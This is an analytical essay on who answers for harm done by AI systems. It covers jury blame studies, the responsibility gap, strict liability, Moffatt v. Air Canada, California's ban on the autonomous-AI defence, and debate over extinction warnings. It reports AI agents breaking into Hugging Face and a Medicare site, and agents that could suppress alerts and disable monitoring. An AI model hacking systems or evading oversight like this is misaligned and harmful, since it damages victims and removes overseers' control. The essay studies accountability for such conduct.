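Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to describe fault that jurors had given to the AI going to the victim or the user instead of the company. If the company should take over the AI's entire share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had faulted the AI (73%). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), meaning that someone other than the company ended up with more than a proportional share. The lower figure is better evidence of bias, since a juror who scales up every share hasn't changed their mind about the victim's fault relative to the company's. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that victims took on blame as well as users.

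Perceived mind was only weakly linked to the fault jurors gave the AI. Jurors rated how far the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. Fault had a correlation of 0.12 with the ratings for planning and self-control and 0.11 with those for feelings, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. Epstein and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.50 in the story with the copyright fine, but they had asked about the AI in the story, not AI in general. Two thirds of the jurors also gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feelings, which left little variation in those ratings to correlate with fault.

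Every juror read the same descriptions, so this experiment can't show how calling an AI an agent affects blame. It shows where blame goes once people have put it on the AI. Earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues review disagree about what happens to companies. In one, people who read about a moral violation by an AI judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it, which fits the critics' charge. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines and expected developers to pay more.

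### The metaphors people choose

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for their own descriptions of AI, whereas experimenters choose the descriptions their participants read. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 people what metaphor best describes how AI works. After discarding answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors".

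The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant and a robot at 8% each. Only 1% of people compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief. To find out how human each metaphor made AI seem, the researchers used a language model to calculate

A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

where P is the probability of each pronoun in a sentence about AI. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so A is above zero and the teacher metaphor counts as anthropomorphic. The share of such metaphors rose by 34% over the period. A separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while one for competence fell by 8%. Descriptions of AI as a friend, a teacher or an assistant became more common, and descriptions of it as a computer or a search engine became rarer.

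The metaphors people used for AI also correlated with their attitudes toward it. Age, sex, race, survey date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. The survey can't establish whether a metaphor creates trust or only expresses it, and it included no questions about blame.

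"Alien" isn't among the 20 dominant metaphors. The nearest are a life form that may grow beyond human control and an unexplored realm such as the ocean or outer space, each at about 2%. People who chose the unexplored realm mostly wrote about discovery and beauty rather than fear, and people who compared AI to a god showed trust in it. Together, these findings are a reason not to assume that an inhuman image makes people wary.

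### What might "alien" do?

None of these studies tests alien framing directly. SARA is described as planning pictures like a human artist, and the word "alien" is supposed to discourage that comparison, so results for humanlike wording may not apply to alien framing.

Cheng and colleagues mention research on crime that suggests a better design. People who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. Researchers could likewise give people the same account of the Hugging Face attack, changing only whether it refers to alien minds, AI agents or OpenAI's software. They could then ask people how much they blame the agents, OpenAI's staff and the company separately, so that blaming one wouldn't automatically excuse another.

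Even this experiment would measure only reactions to a few paragraphs. Participants in such experiments usually know only what they read in the story, whereas the public hears about a real incident for months from reporters, prosecutors and rival companies, and may have disliked the company beforehand. Carro and Lagnado also caution that people's ratings may not match how they would behave.

It isn't obvious whether calling AI alien would move blame away from companies or toward them. In Carro and Lagnado's study, when a malicious user ordered the hacking, participants thought the developer was better placed than anyone else to foresee the harm. Readers who learn that an alien mind did something its makers couldn't have predicted may excuse the makers. Others may ask why a company that believed it had an alien mind switched off some of the safeguards.

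## Can a system surprise its makers and they still answer for it?

Some people excuse a company when its AI does something unforeseeable, reasoning that nobody at the company is to blame because nobody chose what the system did. Philosophers have defended this inference without describing AI as alien.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made the best-known defence in 2004, arguing in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would do harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. He starts from a condition most people accept, that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer hands control to the user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle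 explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a hole because a sandstorm hides the ground and signals take twenty minutes to arrive. We call that an accident, and society bears the cost.

Matthias thinks learning machines will make this last kind of case much more common. He imagines a set of lifts that learn by trial and error how people move around a tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer told the lifts to do this; the system had changed its own settings after installation. The manufacturer can't remove all such errors in advance, because the system learns by making errors, and no human supervisor could keep up with sixteen lifts in real time. Matthias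 adds that society won't give up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them, and calls this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, and *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* names him and Matthias as defenders of the gap.

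### Deployment as a choice

Matthias himself gives much of the first reply. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it didn't properly warn buyers of the dangers. Selling a lift is a separate act from stranding an executive, and the manufacturer fully controls the sale. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink and then drive. A company can likewise be responsible without knowing which rule its system will break, if it knows that the system is likely to break some.

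In another footnote, Matthias rejects knowledge of that kind. He says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing close to their best, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people assign responsibility on the basis of statistics all the time. A manufacturer that knows one in a thousand of its kettles will catch fire shouldn't sell them, even if it can't predict which ones will.

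The reply works only if the company had a reasonable alternative, which is why Matthias's claim that society needs these machines matters. He compares a learning lift with a simpler one that can't cope with the building. An engineer could also add a fixed rule to the learning lift, sending a car to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the learned program would otherwise do. Nobody would need to understand the program to write that rule. If the executive waited half an hour because nobody had added it, that failure would be part of the explanation. Such limits are harder to write for an agent with internet access, but sandboxes and alarms serve the same purpose.

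Today's language models also fit the argument less well than the lifts do. The lifts learn after the manufacturer sells them, but developers usually fix a language model's weights before release. Most of the model's learning therefore happens on the developer's computers, with tasks and rewards that its staff chose. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was also the operator, so it had not handed control to anyone else.

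These replies leave part of the responsibility gap open. A developer might test a system thoroughly, publish its dangers and add every known safeguard, and the system might still hurt somebody in a way nobody had imagined. Calling that developer reckless would be unfair, but blame is only one kind of responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into at least four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent future harm. A developer who isn't culpable can still owe the victim and the public an explanation and have a duty to fix the system.

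### Builders, artifacts and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter warned of "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The four researchers who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper replied three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that such language deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text and "misattributes agency". "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' outputs.

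They were right about accountability, but the pause letter hadn't denied it. The letter asked the laboratories to stop, and its list of measures for governments included liability for harm caused by AI. Saying that an AI did something doesn't excuse its makers, just as saying "the dog bit the postman" doesn't excuse the dog's owner. The statement was more convincing when it accused the letter of ignoring workers, artists and others whom AI companies were already harming. A pause in training would have done nothing for the Kenyans who had filtered descriptions of torture for ChatGPT.

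In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the unpredictability of AI systems against the companies that make them. They say that these systems are "grown, not crafted", which is nearly Pachocki's "grown more than designed", and that training a system to behave well can leave it with aims that nobody intended. On their view, much as a bridge shouldn't open if its engineer can't say whether it will stand, a company's admission that it doesn't understand what it is building is a reason to shut the project down. Pachocki's company still trains such systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods and that governments should stop every company from trying.

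Their argument is therefore a poor example of alien framing that excuses companies, but it has other weaknesses. The prediction that superhuman AI would kill everyone needs much more support than the observation that developers can't read their models, and a reader can accept the observation without the prediction. A ban on future systems doesn't settle who should pay for the damage existing ones do. The "anyone" in the title suits an argument about a whole industry better than an inquiry into what one company's staff did in a particular week.

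### Tigers, elephants and strict liability

Under strict liability, a person must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. Courts in England and the United States have long applied it to people who keep wild animals. The owner of a tiger is liable however strong the cage was and however gentle the tiger had always seemed. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was dangerous.

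An English judge applied this rule to a circus elephant in *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957). A small dog frightened the elephant, which knocked over a fairground booth and injured a woman inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because the law classed elephants as a dangerous species.

A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does even if nobody could have predicted it, and a large part of the reason is that tigers are hard to predict. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, so they have some grounds for trusting a new dog until it misbehaves, but they have no such grounds with tigers. Pachocki says that people can't assume an AI system will follow human principles by default. If he is right, his product is more like a tiger than a dog, and its strangeness increases its keeper's responsibility to other people.

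Strangeness alone isn't enough. In American law, an animal counts as wild for this purpose only if its kind is likely to injure people unless restrained. An exotic snail doesn't qualify, however strange it is. Anyone who wanted a similar rule for AI would need evidence that a class of systems is dangerous, and calling them "alien" isn't evidence of that. The closest existing category for a company's conduct is "abnormally dangerous activities", such as blasting, which can hurt neighbours even when everyone involved takes care.

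Gabriel Weil, a law professor concerned about AI catastrophe, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should put the training and release of advanced AI in this category. His argument addresses the problem behind the critics' charge. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, a company may have taken every known precaution and so avoid liability for the harm its model causes. Under strict liability, the company would be liable even if it had taken those precautions.

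It also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a company would earn $5 million from a test. Suppose too that, after every reasonable precaution, there is still a 2% chance of the test doing $500 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million

Under a negligence rule, the careful company pays none of this, so it has a reason to run the test. Under strict liability, it can expect to lose $5 million overall, so it has a reason to cancel the test.

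No company could pay for a true catastrophe, so Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. One way to write the idea is

D = pH / q

where p is the chance that the system causes a catastrophe, H is the cost of the catastrophe, and q is the chance of the smaller accident that brings the company to court. If p is 1 in 100,000, H is $1 trillion and q is 1 in 100, D comes to $1 billion. The arithmetic is easy, but a jury would have to settle on p, and experts' estimates of it differ enormously. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and rarely let them exceed nine times the ordinary damages. Weil's proposal would need judges or legislators to change those habits.

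### Air Canada's chatbot

The most famous attempt to blame a chatbot involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. A page linked in its answer correctly said that the fare could not be claimed after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

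In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, as tribunal member Christopher Rivers summarised it, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that this was "in effect" a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and people often report that description as Air Canada's own. Because the airline's argument covered human staff as well as the chatbot, it would have been just as bad if an employee had given the wrong answer. Air Canada was trying to avoid responsibility, but it wasn't claiming that its software was a mysterious new being.

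Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He then applied the usual test for negligent misrepresentation and found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had given misleading information without taking reasonable care to make it accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, and Rivers could decide the case without knowing.

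Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for the two flights and, by Rivers's calculation, should have paid 979.48. The award was therefore

650.88 damages + 36.14 interest + 125.00 fees = 812.02 dollars

In a message to fellow scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Rivers did not need to go deeper, because anyone at the airline could have compared the chatbot's answer with the refund policy. The case gives little guidance on what reasonable care would mean for an agent that can do thousands of things its developer never thought to check.

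### The defence that California banned

When California's legislators passed the bill AB 316, they had an analysis that cited the Air Canada case as an attempt to blame an AI system. The analysis, the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), relies on a news report that attributes Rivers's words to the airline. The analysis also acknowledges that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with such a defence.

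The bill became California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Two business groups had worried that the bill would keep such evidence out of court, and senators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that it wouldn't. The Assembly then approved it 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

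Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the law doesn't create strict liability. A company can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. The remaining defense is the stronger of the two, and Matthias's argument depends on the same claim.

Nobody seems to have tested section 1714.46 in a prominent case yet, but a suit by the attorney general, Rob Bonta, may do so. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" given the company's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Bonta is making the deployment reply to Matthias as a legal claim. He also dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok",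 whereas OpenAI had written of dangerous actions "that no human directed". If the section applies when the state is the plaintiff, the lack of human direction can't be a defence in itself, though OpenAI could use the same facts to argue that it didn't foresee the attack.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Any of those incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would weaken a claim that it was surprised. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesman complains that the suit singles OpenAI out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The complaint may be fair, but OpenAI could have expected a problem that every major lab has identified. The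 state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on either claim.

### What OpenAI told the Australian inquiry

OpenAI had already faced similar questions in Australia. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of its agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending and had just failed to get non-public data from another government body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

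Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes his apology: "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He also said that the breach itself "should not have happened", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He called the agent's breach accidental, but accepted that OpenAI had to answer for it.

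Kwon used surprise to explain the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned its lesson "because of the novelty of this situation". Novelty is a poor excuse. The agent's behaviour may have been new, but a company that discovers it has broken into somebody's computer doesn't need to understand why the agent behaved as it did to know that it should tell them. Sam Altman had also met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Kwon sensibly advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, but he was asking the victims to do some of the work of controlling OpenAI's agents.

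His most useful answer was that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that sounds if one of them uses the internet in a forbidden way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about a more recent hack within 48 hours. OpenAI still couldn't predict what its agents would do, but monitoring let it find out sooner, and it could have chosen to monitor them this way before June. The committee later recommended independent audits and compulsory incident reports, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

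### Europe's rule for unexpected behaviour

The European Union has gone further than California. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In judging whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Contrary to Matthias, the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

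The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so it will take time to see how courts interpret the new ones.

In the United States, it's still uncertain whether a chatbot is a product. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a San Francisco court is coordinating twelve lawsuits that allege ChatGPT caused users psychological harm, and OpenAI's filings call the chatbot a "software based service". Product liability traditionally doesn't cover services. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that in a similar case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a judge let claims about defective design proceed, but the parties settled before the court ruled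 on the merits.

The European rules have limits too. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss, such as injury and damage to private property, so Hugging Face couldn't have used them. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded that defence. The defence brings back part of the responsibility gap. A court could decide that the developer knew its model might behave unexpectedly and that this unpredictability was the defect. Or it could decide that a defect has to be something more specific, which nobody could have found.

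### What a claimant may still be unable to prove

Courts often face the same question when they decide what a careless person should have foreseen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case of 1963, workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The judges found for the boy even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. By that reasoning, it would have been enough for OpenAI to foresee that agents with weakened safeguards might break into someone else's computers. It wouldn't have needed to foresee a message board or an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

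This helps a claimant only if the harm belongs to a familiar type. If no AI system has caused that kind of harm before, the claimant may have to show that the developer should have imagined it. A negligence claimant also has to show which precaution would have prevented the harm. That is easy when staff ignored an alarm, but very hard when the fault lies somewhere in months of training that the company's own scientists can't interpret.

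Most of the evidence is on the company's computers. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australian officials might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed them. Even the company's records may be incomplete. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI found agents inside the company able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The European directive helps by letting courts order disclosure and, in very complex cases, presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. A second European proposal would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

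Responsibility is even harder to assign when several parties have shaped the system. One company may publish a model's weights, another may retrain it, a third may connect it to a bank's computers, and a customer may then give it a reckless instruction. Each can truthfully say that it didn't foresee what the others would do, so the victim might go uncompensated. We can explain that without calling the AI "alien", because all of these parties are human or run by humans.

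## Does talk of alien or superhuman AI serve the industry?

A company can gain from frightening descriptions of its product even if no court accepts them as an excuse. Many people suspected this in September 2026, when human extinction suddenly became a popular subject. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people thought Hubinger's post was either a blunder or deliberate marketing.

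Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown a few days later. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, though neither endorsed his whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

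People who dismiss such warnings as hype usually combine four claims, any of which could be true without the others: that talk of superhuman AI raises money, that it wins companies the regulation they want, that it draws attention away from present harms, and that the speakers don't believe it. There is good evidence that the leading companies could benefit from some of the rules they propose, though they haven't yet got them. The evidence that fear raises money is thin. Experiments mostly suggest that such talk doesn't distract ordinary readers from present harms, and a good deal of evidence suggests that the speakers believe what they say.

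### The case that fear sells

When Vinsel proposed the term "criti-hype" in 2021, his targets included critics of social media who took companies' boasts that they steer what millions of people do and repeated them as accusations. Even a sincere warning can be criti-hype. But the term fits only if the claim about the product is inflated, so someone has to check the claim before applying the term. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, so a warning that agents can hack companies isn't criti-hype, even if salespeople might find it useful.

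Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at DAIR, made a similar case about AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, an interview with Jaffe, Bender calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that works like "magic fairy dust" on venture capitalists. She argues that boosters and doomers both say AI is inevitable and very powerful, though boosters say it is about to solve all our problems and doomers say it is about to kill us. "This is the same position," she says, because both groups persuade customers that the products must be good and persuade policymakers that they couldn't possibly understand the products. The two groups do share a premise about how powerful AI will be. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI, so they don't hold the same position as the companies' salesmen.

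The British magazine Prospect applied the argument to the Coxon affair, complaining that journalists had hardly asked where the extinction claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect argued that the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so their warnings also promote them as geniuses.

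Atal Ahmadzai goes further in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026), describing a "calculated campaign of fearmongering" that builds up AI's mystique and shields companies from accountability. He compares talk of rogue AI with the legal personhood that the English crown gave the East India Company. The comparison is awkward because legal personhood also allows victims to sue a company. The companies' public language also can't show that the campaign was calculated. For that, a reader would want internal messages or a witness, and the best-known witness of that month, Coxon, accused his employer of recklessness, not of pretending.

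The Italian site Key4biz makes a more specific complaint about Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind". Pachocki wrote that the need to defend against hostile AI was the most convincing argument for continuing to train more capable models quickly. The danger created by the technology thus becomes a reason to build more of it. Key4biz calls this the "marketing of fear", in which the few companies with enough money and expertise to control AI become more valuable the more incomprehensible and dangerous it sounds.

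### Does it raise money?

The same description of AI might strike a general as a threat and an investor as an attractive product. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers that compared future systems to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz counted that phrase 12 times in the essay, which it thought also worked as a "positioning statement".

Companies have raised a great deal of money while warning about the dangers of AI. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was promoting a possible market of $30 trillion ahead of its listing, which raised tens of billions of dollars. But Karpf also mentions that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row, which would interest investors whatever its chief executive said about extinction.

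The timing of the warnings offers a slightly better test. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how public talk of extinction had died away since 2023. In the spring of 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank still led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI. AI companies evidently didn't need a frightened public to raise money, although fear may have helped a little or at an earlier stage.

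Talk like this would hurt most industries. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Critics can reply that investors take warnings of catastrophe as proof that the technology is powerful. That is plausible, but establishing it would require showing investors the same financial figures with and without the warnings, and apparently nobody has done so.

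### Does it win the rules that companies want?

In his essay, Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says all the proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because governments would make its rivals adopt tests it already carries out.

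Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who sits among its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows a milder form of the problem, since OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

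Some of this criticism has since lost force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such laws would bind Anthropic too, but they could still suit it better than its competitors, because compliance costs don't grow in proportion to sales. Testing that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in AI sales, but half the revenue of one with $40 million. This is what Key4biz means by calling fear a barrier to entry. Lawmakers can lower the barrier by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

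The political right makes the same charge. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Amodei of trying to create an "AI cartel" in which the companies that raced ahead stop others from catching up. Whether a slowdown would do this depends on how it worked. Suppose a company is six months behind the leader. If everybody moves at half speed, it needs a year to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's products stay ahead for longer. If the rule holds back only the most advanced models, the follower catches up within six months. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like the half-speed version. He would also keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He acknowledges that some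 of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging". Competition law is one obvious reason, since rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are acting quite like a cartel.

Companies' private actions are better evidence than their potential gains. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their draft AI law, so that general-purpose systems like its own wouldn't automatically count as high-risk. In 2024 Jason Kwon, the executive who later apologised to the Australian inquiry, wrote to oppose SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws. He later backed out of a second donation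 of $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

OpenAI has asked for regulation in general but resisted several specific regulations, which is good evidence of self-interest but poor evidence that frightening talk works as a lobbying method. Trump and China both rejected a slowdown. Amodei's speed limits are still only a proposal, and the companies' opponents now quote the companies' own warnings against them. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the Coxon affair with a plan to ban superintelligence.

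### Does it distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

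The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

| | February: 3,000 Americans | May: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | June: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, uncertain |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
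| Immediate harms would be serious (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

If the stories distracted people, the numbers in the lower three rows should be negative. Only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will succeed by luck:

0.05 × 69 ≈ 3.5

After they corrected for this, the fall in May just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051. The fall did not appear again in the larger June experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

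This is strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. Risk-focused researchers have welcomed it, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, uses it to argue that one worry about AI tends to support another. But participants rated the risks separately, straight after reading, and could worry more about all of them. An editor with one front page, or a minister choosing a conference theme, has to leave some risks out.

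Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In a later test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. One suggested reason is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. On this evidence, campaigners who talk only about extinction may be missing a chance to mobilise people, which is a different problem from distracting people who would otherwise have campaigned about something else. Coxon's 110 million views don't contradict this finding, since people can look at a post without acting on it.

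Critics have a better case about the effect of such talk on governments. *Big bang, low bar* describes how concern about existential risk reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament within months in 2023. Britain then held an international summit at Bletchley Park about the most advanced models, and gave most of the summit's limited time to future dangers. More than a hundred organisations and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, signed a letter complaining that the summit marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

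It is harder to show that this left anyone less protected. A House of Lords committee soon called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers hiring, credit and policing as well as the largest models. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over risks to consumers in the same weeks that senators were discussing extinction. Axios noted that Americans had already been souring on AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Somebody could settle the question by measuring how much attention newspapers and legislatures gave to present harms in 2023, in the quiet years that followed, and after Coxon's post. If talk of extinction crowds out other subjects, present harms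 should have got more attention in the quiet years.

### Do the speakers believe it?

Warnings about superhuman AI predate OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Prospect cites the same novel as evidence that the fear comes from fiction, but the fear may both come from fiction and be justified. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before he had a company to promote.

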